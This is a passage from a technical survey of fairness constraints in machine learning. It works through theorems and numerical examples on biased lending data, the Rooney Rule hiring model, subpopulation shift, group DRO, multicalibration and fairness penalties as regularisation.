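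Most real populations have no gap. For these, Sharma and Deshpande use a classifier that can abstain, passing uncertain cases to a human at a fixed penalty. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the best such classifier approves people whose probability is at least 90%, refuses those at 10% or below, and abstains on the rest. They prove that if this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the usual inequalities hold, then the best fair classifier trained on biased data makes the same decisions about all of those people.

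The proof, though, assumes at one step that nobody falls in the range where the classifier abstains, which takes away the generality that the theorem was meant to add. Without that assumption the theorem can fail even on clean data:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 people | 100 people |
| 80% | 50 people | none |
| 20% | 50 people | none |
| 10% | 50 people | 100 people |

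Among the people the abstaining classifier decides on, it approves 90% of repayers in both groups, so it meets the condition. Over the whole population, approving everyone who is more likely than not to repay gives true positive rates of 85% in group A and 90% in group B. If the learner may make some decisions at random, it loses the least accuracy in equalising these rates by refusing about one in eighteen of the group B applicants who are 90% likely to repay. The abstaining classifier would have approved them all. The theorem does hold if we also require that the uncertain range contains the same share of each group's repayers.

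A further extension drops the assumption that the learner can choose any classifier, but it covers only much milder bias. A bank might be restricted to linear models, and the best linear model need not be a cut-off on the true probability. Sharma and Deshpande instead assume that the best available classifier is fair and robust, meaning that it would remain the best if the probabilities shifted by up to a small amount ε. One of their conditions is that β_POS lies within a proportion ε of β_NEG. Group B may lose nearly all its data, but it has to lose positives and negatives at nearly the same rate. In the example with 720 people, h* is robust only for ε below 1/12, so this theorem would allow a difference of up to about 8% between the two survival rates. The actual difference is 67%, which is well within the range the original theorem allows.

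### Bias that repeats

Records often pass through several biased steps, as when each year's lending decisions shape the next year's data. Sharma and Deshpande model this by applying the same kind of bias t times, and they reach pessimistic conclusions. They state that if β_NEG is below 1, equal opportunity cannot recover h* as t grows without limit. They also give a maximum number of rounds:

t < log K / log(1/β_NEG), where K = (1 − 2η)(1 − r)/((1 − η)r) − η/(1 − η) + 2.

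With η = 1/3 and r = 1/4, K is 3. If each round keeps at least 90% of group B's negatives (β_NEG = 0.9), the formula gives a limit of 10.4 rounds.

Both conclusions conflict with the one-round theorem. Suppose each round deletes a random tenth of group B's remaining records, regardless of label, and no records are mislabeled. After eleven rounds only 31% of the records remain, but they are still a random sample of group B. ERM would find h* with or without the equal opportunity constraint.

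The proof of the first conclusion holds λ fixed as β_NEG^t shrinks towards zero, although λ can shrink too. The formula for the maximum comes from replacing several quantities with their worst possible values, so it can show how long recovery is guaranteed but not when recovery becomes impossible.

A better answer follows from the one-round theorem, because any number of rounds has the same effect as one suitably chosen round. After t rounds, let a be the share of group B's true positives that the data still record as positive, m the share that they record as negative, and n the share of true negatives that remain. Inequality (1) becomes

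(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(a − m) − ηn] > 0.

The bracket still cannot fall below −1. If group B is small enough for the original guarantee to hold under any amount of bias, the guarantee also holds after any number of rounds, provided some recorded positives remain to measure a true positive rate.

Repetition does matter when group B is larger. Suppose the two groups are the same size, η is 1/3, no data go missing, and each round relabels a tenth of group B's remaining recorded positives as negatives. Unconstrained ERM stops recovering h* in the third round, when 73% of group B's positives still have the right label. Equal opportunity recovers h* through the sixth round and fails in the seventh, when fewer than half of those positives are still labeled correctly. If group B were only a quarter of the population, equal opportunity would never fail.

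### Demographic parity and the missing applicants

The two papers also appear to conflict on demographic parity, which excludes h* when positives are missing from group B's records. In Blum and Stangl's example, η is 0, h* approves half of each group, and half of group B's positives go missing, so h* approves only a third of the remaining group B members. But with the same numbers, both conditions of Sharma and Deshpande's theorem on demographic parity hold, so h* should be recoverable.

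The explanation is in their appendix, which calculates approval rates over the original population, before any records are lost. On that population h* approves half of each group, which satisfies parity. The theorem also averages errors over the original population, using the distorted label probabilities. It therefore applies to a learner that has every applicant's file and has lost only information about the labels. Blum and Stangl's learner has only the surviving records and checks the constraint on those, so their negative result still holds for that learner.

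The difference could matter in practice because demographic parity is the only criterion here that can be checked without labels. A bank that keeps every application on file, including those from people who borrowed elsewhere, could measure approval rates on all of them, so the missing repayers would no longer make the correct rule look unfair.

### The shortlist model behind the argument

Blum and Stangl took their idea from a model of hiring in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018). Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 and many companies have since copied. The league's version requires a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether such a rule can improve the quality of the shortlist, leaving aside any other reason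 for having it.

In their model, a committee picks a shortlist from n candidates in group A and αn in group B, where α is at most 1. Each candidate has a potential, such as the revenue an executive would bring in, and both groups draw their potentials from the same distribution. This assumption plays the same role as equal base rates in the lending model. The committee sees group A's potentials correctly but divides group B's by a bias factor β greater than 1, so it ranks candidates correctly within group B but underrates them relative to group A. The rule changes the committee's shortlist only if it contains nobody from group B, by replacing the lowest-ranked finalist with group B's best candidate.

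Potentials follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding t is t^−(1+δ), so that a few people are far better than everyone else. The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B. With two places on the shortlist, the rule then swaps the second-best person in group A for the best person in group B. For large n, this raises the expected total when

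α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1+δ).

When δ = 1 and there are 100 candidates in group A and 30 in group B, the best candidate in group A has an expected potential of about 17.7 and the second best about 8.9, while the best in group B has about 9.7. The rule replaces the second-best group A candidate with the best from group B, which raises the shortlist's expected total from 26.6 to 27.4. If group B had only 20 candidates, their best would have an expected potential of 7.9, and the rule would make the shortlist worse. With δ = 1 and 100 candidates in group A, the rule raises the expected total only if group B has more than 25 candidates.

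When the bias is finite, the fact that the committee passed over a candidate is some evidence that the candidate really is weaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact condition that takes this into account. For δ = 1 and two places it simplifies to

2√α · [(1 + c)^(3/2) − √c(c + 3/2)] > 1, where c = α/β².

The left side rises with β, so for any α the rule either becomes worthwhile above some minimum bias or is never worthwhile. The minimum β is about 1.85 when the groups are the same size, about 2.9 when group B is half the size of group A, and about 8.9 at α = 0.3. At α = 0.25 or less, no bias is large enough. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. With α = 0.3 and β = 10, the rule helps at δ = 1 but hurts at δ = 0.5, where candidates are further apart, so even a tenfold bias changes the ranking less often. If the rule helps with a shortlist of k places, it also helps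 with k + 1.

The result for reserved places is weaker than the recovery theorem. Equal opportunity can recover h* however severe the bias is, if group B is small enough, whereas a reserved place helps only when the bias is large and group B is not too small. The measure of success is also different: the expected total rather than the number of correct decisions. At α = 0.3, β = 10 and δ = 1, the person the rule brings in is better than the person they replace only about 40% of the time, but the expected total still rises because the good swaps gain more than the bad ones lose. A committee that counted correct decisions, as classification accuracy does, would conclude that the rule does harm.

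A committee that knew β could multiply group B's scores by it and would not need the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from past hiring. Suppose a firm has made one hire a year for 20 years, always with α = 0.3 and δ = 1, and only one of the 20 came from group B. Without bias, we would expect between four and five. The most likely value of β is then √(19 × 0.3), or about 2.4. Within the model, this is clear evidence of bias, but it is well below the 8.9 at which reserving one of two places would be worthwhile.

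Later papers have changed the model in other ways. *Selection Problems* covers a single decision, but a committee may also learn from the people it hires. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) adds this learning. In its model, the committee's bias falls at a rate of roughly one over the length of the shortlist with the rule, and one over the number of candidates without it. With hundreds of candidates for a shortlist of four, the rule speeds up the learning a great deal, a benefit that a calculation for one shortlist leaves out. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) covers the constraints that suit candidates who belong to more than one affected group.

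### When one group's scores are noisier

A fairness constraint can improve selection even when nobody is biased. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), Emelianov, Gast and colleagues assume that scores are right on average for both groups but less precise for one of them. For example, a recruiter might find it harder to judge applicants from foreign schools. They also assume that true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups and that the recruiter does not know how precise the scores are.

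If the recruiter takes the highest scores and selects fewer than half of the candidates, the noisier group gets more than its share of places, because extreme scores are more common in that group. Many of those scores are due to luck. Emelianov and colleagues prove that demographic parity raises the average quality of the people selected at every selection fraction except one half, where taking the highest scores already gives equal rates. A looser rule, such as the American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other's, never lowers quality but improves it less than full parity does.

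We can work out an example with their formulas. Suppose the groups are the same size and the recruiter selects 10% of all candidates. One group's scores are exact, while the other's contain noise whose variance is three times that of true quality. We measure quality in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| How the recruiter selects | Noisier group selected | Other group selected | Average quality of those selected |
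|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 17.1% | 2.9% | 0.96 |
| Equal rates for both groups | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| Best possible, knowing the noise | 2.9% | 17.1% | 1.44 |

Parity gets most of the available improvement without anyone measuring the noise. It works for much the same reason as the reserved place on the shortlist, since it stops the recruiter from comparing scores across groups when scores are comparable only within each group.

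But the last row of the table shows that accuracy need not favour the disadvantaged group. A recruiter who knew the noise levels would select even fewer people from the noisier group than parity allows. If employers have less experience of judging a minority, its scores may well be noisier, and in this model parity would then take places away from it. Emelianov and colleagues stress that their result depends on which group has noisier scores, whether or not that group is the minority. They also warn that parity may not help a recruiter who already takes group membership into account.

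The gain is less certain when selection has two stages. If the recruiter interviews the people on the shortlist, learns their true quality and hires the best, shortlisting some people who scored high by luck does little harm because the interview screens them out. Parity on the shortlist still helps when the recruiter interviews only slightly more people than there are jobs, or a large share of all applicants. Between those extremes, parity can lower the quality of the final hires, but by much less than it raises quality in the other cases.

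## Fairness constraints and robustness to distribution shift

Subpopulation shift changes only the groups' proportions, whereas most of the biases discussed so far distorted group B's own records. For example, a bank might hold four times as many records from group A as from group B, then open branches in a region where the groups are equally common. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study whether a fairness constraint corrects for this shift. They find that the constraint can raise or lower accuracy, and they identify which shifts it cancels.

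### Risk profiles

Their main tool is the risk profile, a list of a classifier's error rates with one entry per group. A classifier that gets 10% of group A and 30% of group B wrong has the profile (10%, 30%). Its overall error is a weighted sum of the entries, and the weights are the groups' shares of the data:

error = (share of A) × (error on A) + (share of B) × (error on B).

In records that are 80% group A, this classifier's error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In a population split equally between the two groups, it is 20%. Subpopulation shift changes the groups' weights but not the classifier's error rate within each group, so ERM minimises a sum with the wrong weights.

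We can plot each available classifier as a point, with its error on group A on the horizontal axis and its error on group B on the vertical axis. If the bank may choose at random between classifiers, the points fill a convex region. To find the classifier that ERM selects, we slide a straight line, whose slope depends on the group shares, towards the origin until it touches only the edge of the region. When group A dominates the records, the line is steep and touches the region at a point where group A's error is low and group B's is high. Changing the shares tilts the line and moves the point of contact.

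The points that ERM can reach in this way lie on the Pareto frontier, the part of the edge where one group's error can fall only if the other's rises. The points where both groups have equal error rates, which Maity and colleagues call risk parity, lie on the diagonal. A learner constrained to risk parity picks the achievable point on the diagonal closest to the origin.

The tilt of the line makes no difference to a bank that has enough data and can use a separate rule for each group. Such a bank can minimise the two errors independently, so the frontier shrinks to a single corner. ERM finds that corner whatever the shares, and a constraint can at best match it. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) notes that several other criteria, including worst-group training (discussed below), then choose the same corner. Subpopulation shift therefore matters when one rule has to serve both groups,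 perhaps because the law forbids using group membership or the model is too simple, or when group B has too few records to learn from.

### When equal error rates help

Suppose that ERM has the profile (10%, 30%) and that the best classifier with equal error rates has (18%, 18%). Their overall errors depend on who is in the population:

| Group A's share of the population | Unconstrained ERM | Equal error rates |
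|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 18% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 24% | 18% |

The constraint helps only where group A makes up less than 60% of the population. Theorem 3.2 gives the general threshold for two groups when, as here, ERM has the higher error on the minority:

threshold = (ERM's error on B − shared error) / (ERM's error on B − ERM's error on A) = (30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%.

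Group A's share of the training data can never be below the threshold, because ERM would then have selected the classifier with equal error rates. A small shift may therefore not be enough for the constraint to improve accuracy. If group A makes up 80% of the records but 65% of the population, the constraint still lowers accuracy. If equalising the error rates raises both above 30%, the constraint lowers accuracy in every population.

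Maity and colleagues illustrate the crossover with simulated data in which one group supplies 80% of the training examples. The constraint's benefit turns into a loss as the minority's share of the test population falls. The simulation uses demographic parity, but the theorem concerns equal error rates, so the result shows the pattern without testing the theorem's formula.

The last column of the table never changes, so in one sense fairness brings robustness. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as this kind of stability. They prove that a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate does not change when the group shares change. If it approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from zero to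 100%. Equal opportunity likewise keeps the true positive rate constant when the groups' shares of the applicants who would repay change. But a stable classifier can still be inaccurate, such as one that refuses everyone and so has an approval rate of zero in every population.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove that when the region of achievable group errors is convex, every point on its frontier minimises some weighted sum of the groups' errors. So if (18%, 18%) is on the frontier, ordinary ERM would have chosen it under some set of group shares. For a bank that cares only about accuracy, imposing equal errors therefore amounts to guessing those shares. The guess may be better than the shares in the records, but the constraint uses no information about the population the bank will serve. Asiaee and Aryan accordingly describe the gain in accuracy as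 accidental compensation for a population mismatch, which a learner who knows the right shares can correct directly by reweighting.

### Which shifts a constraint absorbs

The guess is exactly right if the best classifier on the true distribution has equal error rates across the two groups. The overall error of any classifier with equal error rates stays the same when the groups' shares of the data change, so a constrained learner ranks these classifiers correctly even if group A makes up 99% of the records. It therefore finds the one with the lowest error, which by assumption is the best classifier overall.

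Maity and colleagues extend this reasoning to criteria that compare people with the same label. The profile now has four entries, for the repayers and the defaulters in each group. Equalized odds requires the error on repayers, e₁, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the error on defaulters, e₀. For any classifier that meets it, the training error is

(share of repayers in the records) × e₁ + (share of defaulters in the records) × e₀.

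The group shares no longer appear, so Corollary 4.4 follows. If the best classifier on the true distribution satisfies equalized odds, and the records contain the right overall proportions of repayers and defaulters, then training under the equalized odds constraint recovers that classifier, however rare group B is in the records.

We can split the difference between the training weights and the true weights into two parts. One is orthogonal to the constraint and moves weight between groups within a label. The constraint completely removes the effect of this part, whatever its size, but not the effect of the other part, which changes the overall share of repayers.

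Theorem 4.3 covers shifts that contain both parts. It assumes that the learner may randomise, that the shift leaves every entry of the profile unchanged, and that the best classifier on the true distribution is fair. Recovery then happens if and only if

Σ (training share of each cell) × (R − R*) ≥ 0 for every fair profile R,

where R* is the best classifier's profile and a cell is one combination of group and label. (Maity and colleagues write an equivalent condition in terms of normal cones.) The condition says that no other fair classifier has a lower training error than the best one. A bank that doesn't already know the best classifier can't check it. The corollary is more practical, because a bank might know the overall repayment rate from another source.

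The theorem does explain some earlier numbers. In the example with 720 people, positives made up half of the population but, after the losses from group B, only 45.5% of the records. The best classifier h* gets one third of positives and one third of negatives wrong in each group, so its training error is one third whatever the share of positives in the records. The error from refusing everyone equals the share of positives, and the error from approving everyone equals the share of negatives. So h* has a lower training error than either when positives make up between one third and two thirds of the records, and 45.5% is well inside that range.

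If group B made up three quarters of the population, the same losses would reduce positives to exactly one third of the records, which is the tie that Blum and Stangl's first inequality predicted. This theory does not cover their other kind of bias, mislabelling, because mislabelling changes the error rates within each cell.

The example also shows that a constraint can hurt even when the best classifier is fair. When group B makes up four fifths of the population, positives fall to 31.8% of the records, so the constrained learner refuses everyone and does worse than unconstrained ERM.

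Maity and colleagues make the same point with a triangle of risk profiles whose bottom edge contains the fair profiles. The best profile for the true distribution is at the right-hand end of that edge. The training weights are so distorted that ERM returns the top corner and the constrained learner returns the left-hand end of the edge, which is even further from the best profile than the top corner is. Assuming that the best classifier is fair restricts the true distribution but does not limit how bad the training data can be.

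### Tests on simulated and real data

In their main simulation, Maity and colleagues drew two features for each person from normal distributions that differed by group and label. In the true distribution, each of the four combinations of group and label made up 25% of people. In the training data, they kept the labels evenly balanced, as the corollary requires, and varied one group's share from 2% to 50%. They trained logistic regression with an algorithm that enforces equalized odds by solving a series of weighted problems. The comparison model used the same algorithm with a tolerance so loose that the constraint never applied.

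Over 100 runs, the constrained model's accuracy on the true distribution stayed almost constant as the minority's share of the training data shrank. The unconstrained model was less accurate at every share below 50%. At 2%, it misclassified one of the four cells entirely, for an accuracy of about 75%. At 10%, it was even less accurate, because the few minority examples acted as outliers. When the test data had the same proportions as the training data, the unconstrained model could be more accurate than the constrained one once the minority's share was 20% or less.

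They then turned to COMPAS, a widely used set of records on criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. They divided the defendants into four groups by gender and race (white or non-white). In each of 100 random splits, they trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%. They also tested on a subsample with the four groups equally represented and the proportion of reoffenders unchanged. They repeated the experiment on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income.

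| | Equalized odds | No constraint |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, balanced groups | 65.2% ± 1.3 | 63.4% ± 1.1 |
| COMPAS, original proportions | 66.0% ± 0.9 | 66.8% ± 1.0 |
| Adult, balanced groups | 85.2% ± 0.4 | 84.8% ± 0.5 |
| Adult, original proportions | 84.3% ± 0.3 | 84.7% ± 0.3 |

The pattern matches the theory, but the gains are small. The 1.8-point gain on COMPAS is not much larger than the spread between runs, and the 0.4-point gain on Adult is no larger than the spread. The 100 splits also reuse the same people, so the averages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent samples.

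We can estimate how much the population must shift for the constrained model to match the unconstrained one, because accuracy on a mixture of two populations is the weighted average of the accuracies on each. On COMPAS, the two models would be equally accurate in a population that is about 31% balanced sample and 69% original data. On Adult, the mixture would have to be half and half.

The researchers also built this shift to satisfy the corollary. They kept the labels in proportion and argue that equal group sizes make the best classifier fair if the labels are about equally noisy in every group. The experiment does not test this. The results show that the mechanism works on real features, but not how often real population changes resemble this one.

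### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) can be used when each group's future share of the population is unknown. It chooses the model whose highest group error is lowest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive it from robustness to any mixture of the training groups. Overall error is a weighted average of group errors, so it is highest when the whole population belongs to the group with the highest error. Minimising the worst overall error across all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the highest group error.

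On the map, group DRO often agrees with risk parity. Martinez and colleagues show that if a point on the frontier has equal errors, it is also the point with the lowest worst-group error. The two part ways when one group is harder to predict. Suppose 25% is the lowest error available for group B:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Overall, 80% A | Overall, 50% A | Overall, 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
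| Unconstrained ERM | 10% | 30% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| Group DRO | 12% | 25% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| Equal error rates | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The parity constraint can equalise the groups' errors only by raising group A's. Group DRO leaves group A's error at 12% and has a lower overall error than the parity constraint in every population that includes anyone from group A.

In practice, equalising error rates across groups can raise the error for every group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares this approach with minimising the highest group error, using COMPAS data with groups based on race and gender. The model trained to minimise the highest group error had group errors from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while the model with equalised errors had group errors between 38% and 39%. Changing the proportions of those groups could not make the equalised model more accurate than the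 other.

Group DRO can also fail, however, because it treats the recorded labels as correct. In the bank's mislabelled records, refusing everyone in group B produces 25 recorded errors per 100 people, while the correct rule produces 35. Group B is the worst-off group on those records, so group DRO refuses everyone in it, as ERM does. Suppose we instead count recorded repayers and recorded defaulters as separate groups within A and B. Refusing everyone in group B then has a 100% error rate on its recorded repayers, and group DRO picks the correct rule from the bank's 16.

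Sagawa and colleagues define their groups in that way, by label and another attribute. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table compares standard ERM with group DRO. The average is over test data with the same group proportions as the training data.

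| | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 96.6% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 93.5% | 41.1% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

Compared with ERM, group DRO is about one percentage point less accurate on the original distribution but 12 to 46 points more accurate on the worst group. Even a modest shift toward ERM's worst group would make up for the loss. If about 3% of the test population were replaced with examples from that group, group DRO would be at least as accurate overall as ERM on both image tasks. On MultiNLI, it would take about 8%.

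These gains required strong regularisation or early stopping. A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, leaving every group with zero training error. There is then no trade-off between groups' training errors under ERM, and no worst group for group DRO to prioritise. An equal-error constraint would also fail, because a network with no training errors already satisfies it.

Recent work mostly confirms that worst-group training can raise overall accuracy under shift, though not reliably. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, applied group DRO to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, estimating the groups by clustering instead of using true group labels. On five benchmarks, average accuracy, with every combination of attribute and label weighted equally, rose from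 73.8% to 79.3%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Since equal weighting balances the labels as well as the groups, part of the gain may come from better handling of a rare label.

On ACS Income, a newer census dataset, the results were mixed. For models trained and tested in the same state, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 79.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts both fell, the average from 83.0% to 80.0% and the worst group from 77.0% to 70.9%. When the model was tested in a different state from the one it was trained in, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

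Whether group DRO improves average accuracy also depends on which version of ERM it is compared with. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports average accuracy on four shared benchmarks. Group DRO beats plain ERM on three of them, once by 9.4 points, but it beats a stronger version of ERM on only two of the four and loses on the others. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds that accuracy on a balanced population and worst-group accuracy tend to rise together, which suggests that a method aimed at one will often improve the other.

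All of these methods, and Maity and colleagues' theorems, assume that the mix of people within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested that assumption on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the minority group. Worst-group accuracy dropped for most of the existing robust methods, and one method's fell by about 35%.

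### Multicalibration

Group DRO needs a list of groups, true or estimated, and protects against changes in their shares. Multicalibration is meant to protect against a wider range of shifts, and requires accurate probabilities in a very large collection of overlapping subgroups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. If a model gives each applicant in a set a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay, and the same should hold among the women in that set, the people over 60, the women over 60 and so on.

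Unlike equal approval rates or equal errors, multicalibration is a requirement that the true probabilities always satisfy, so on sound data it never excludes the best predictor. Experience at Meta suggests that it can even help on ordinary data. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that a multicalibration method improved log loss, a standard measure of how good predicted probabilities are, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. But *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found cases in which an ordinary model already had a low multicalibration error, so there may be little to correct.

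The link to distribution shift comes from Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*. They consider an analyst who has labelled data from one population and wants the average outcome in another, such as the death rate. The usual method is to reweight. If people with features x are twice as common in the new population, each counts double. This requires a new set of weights for every new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues instead train one predictor p on the original data so that

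|E[c(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

for every weighting function c in a chosen class. (This is a weaker form of multicalibration, which checks averages over whole subgroups and not at each predicted value.) If c is the weighting that turns the old population into the new one, then the weighted average of y is the new population's true average, and the weighted average of p is the average prediction there. The inequality says that the two differ by at most α. A single predictor therefore works for every shift in the class, and the analyst needn't know in advance which will occur. If no weighting in the class describes the shift exactly, the size of the mismatch adds to the error.

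They tested the method on two American health surveys that sample different mixes of people. Over 15 years, 27.7% of adults in the first survey died, compared with 17.6% in the second. Using the first figure to predict the second gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. The error fell to 2.4 points with reweighting, 1.1 with an ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees), and 0.5 with a multicalibrated one. Multicalibration also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 subgroups by sex, age and ethnicity, but increased it from 0.5 points to 2.2 for people aged 75 and over.

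The class of weightings has to suit the shift. In a second test, on voting data with artificially extreme shifts, a predictor multicalibrated with decision trees performed well when a tree generated the shift but poorly when a logistic model did.

The theorem assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both populations. That holds when only the mix of people changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. It fails in Blum and Stangl's model, where missing repayers lower group B's recorded chance of repaying. In the example with 720 people, a multicalibrated predictor would reproduce the lowered chances, and a bank that relied on them would refuse everyone in group B, as it would under unconstrained ERM. Equal opportunity avoids this because it doesn't require those probabilities to be accurate.

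Accurate averages also don't guarantee accurate decisions about individuals. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. Under covariate shift, a predictor that is multicalibrated over a rich enough class has a squared error within 3γ of the lowest possible, where γ depends on its multicalibration error. The theorem is far too demanding to use as a guarantee. For a predictor with ten possible outputs, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.03 of the lowest possible requires a multicalibration error, also measured in squared terms, below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

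Wu and colleagues also let the weightings depend on both the features and the label, so that the method can handle shifts that change the chance of a positive label. They tested this version on problems with numerical outcomes. When they predicted incomes for occupations absent from the training data, the typical error was 0.487 for ERM, 0.481 for group DRO and 0.428 for their method, compared with 0.332 for a model trained on the new occupations. Choosing the settings differently reduced the error to 0.449 for group DRO and 0.425 for their method. On a task that estimates poverty from satellite images, where higher scores are better, group DRO did worse than both ERM, which scored 0.48, and their method, which scored 0.50. The difference between those two scores is well within the spread of about 0.07.

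## Fairness constraints as regularisation and as prior knowledge

A fairness constraint makes a classifier fit its training data less closely. Statisticians often choose a worse fit on purpose because it can lower error on new data. They call this regularisation, and some researchers use it to explain why fairness constraints can raise accuracy. But the word can refer to two different effects. A constraint might reduce the variance of a model trained on too few records, or it might correct for an error in the records that more records of the same kind would never remove. Blum and Stangl's argument is about correction, and much of the experimental evidence does not separate the two effects.

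### How a worse fit can lower error

The standard example is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard described in 1970 as "biased estimation". Suppose a bank predicts some amount y from one feature x, scaled so that x² averages 1. Its prediction is w·x, and ordinary regression picks the slope w with the lowest average squared error on the records. Ridge regression instead minimises

average of (y − w·x)² + γw².

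The second term penalises steep slopes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With this scaling, the ridge slope is the ordinary slope divided by 1 + γ, so it fits the records worse unless the ordinary slope is zero.

To see why it can still predict better, imagine drawing many samples of records and fitting a slope to each. The average squared error on new customers then splits into three parts, known as the bias-variance decomposition:

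error = noise + (average fitted slope − true slope)² + variance of the fitted slopes.

The noise is the part of y that no slope could predict. The middle term is the squared bias, where "bias" means that the method misses in one direction on average, and has nothing to do with prejudice. If the true slope is 2 and the noise has a variance of 100, the other two terms are:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
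|---|---|---|---|
| 25 records, no penalty | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 records, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,500 records, no penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 records, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The penalty halves the avoidable error with 25 records but makes it 25 times as large with 2,500 records. The best γ equals the variance of the ordinary slope estimate divided by the square of the true slope, so it falls from 1 with 25 records to 0.01 with 2,500, and approaches zero as records accumulate. Nobody knows the true slope, so analysts usually try several penalty strengths and keep the one that predicts best on held-out records.

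### The two penalties side by side

We can write a fairness constraint in a similar way. Instead of minimising training error subject to equal treatment, the learner minimises

training error + λ × (gap between the groups).

This is the Lagrangian form of the constraint, and λ is the same kind of multiplier that Sharma and Deshpande used in their proof. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a game in which one player picks the model that minimises this sum and the other adjusts λ to enforce the constraint.

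Both penalties appear in the objective that Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, use for linear and logistic regression:

prediction loss + λ × (unfairness) + γ × (size of the weights).

Their unfairness term compares people from different groups who had similar outcomes, and it grows when the model gives them different predictions. As they raised the term's weight, λ, their models converged on a single prediction for everyone, much as a very large γ in ridge regression shrinks every slope towards zero.

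Ridge regression penalises the weights directly, but a fairness gap has to be estimated from records, so a model can overfit the fairness penalty too. Cotter and colleagues warn that a classifier that meets a constraint on its training set will usually violate it slightly on new data, and they propose setting λ on a separate validation set. Berk and colleagues found that a group penalty, which lets unfairness in one pair of people cancel unfairness in another, was more prone to overfitting than a penalty on every pair and tended to need a larger γ.

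Fairness penalties and complexity penalties also differ in purpose. Berk and colleagues point out that a complexity penalty always serves prediction, while fairness is a goal in its own right, and they expect pursuing it to reduce accuracy. The survey *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) blurs this distinction when it describes penalties that discourage unfair outcomes and then gives their main objective as preventing overfitting.

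### What happens as the sample grows

A small example shows the difference between variance reduction and correction. Suppose a bank wants to estimate group B's repayment rate, which is really 50%. It has enough records on group A to know that group's rate exactly. It adds the penalty λ(b − a)², where a and b are its estimates for groups A and B. With λ = 1, its estimate for group B is halfway between the rate in group B's records and group A's rate.

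The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points. In the corrupted records, loan officers marked one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters, so the recorded rate is 40% on average.

| Group B's records | No penalty | Penalty, if A's rate is 50% | Penalty, if A's rate is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, sound | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 2,500, sound | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 25, corrupted | 14.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
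| 2,500, corrupted | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

With uncorrupted records, the penalty reduces error only by reducing variance. It removes five points of error with 25 records but only half a point with 2,500. If the groups really differ by five points, it increases error in the larger sample. When the records are corrupted, it still removes five points with 2,500 records or more.

The general formula shows why. Let d be group A's true rate minus group B's, c the amount by which the records understate group B's rate, and v the variance of the recorded rate. Then

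average squared error = [(λd − c)² + v] / (1 + λ)².

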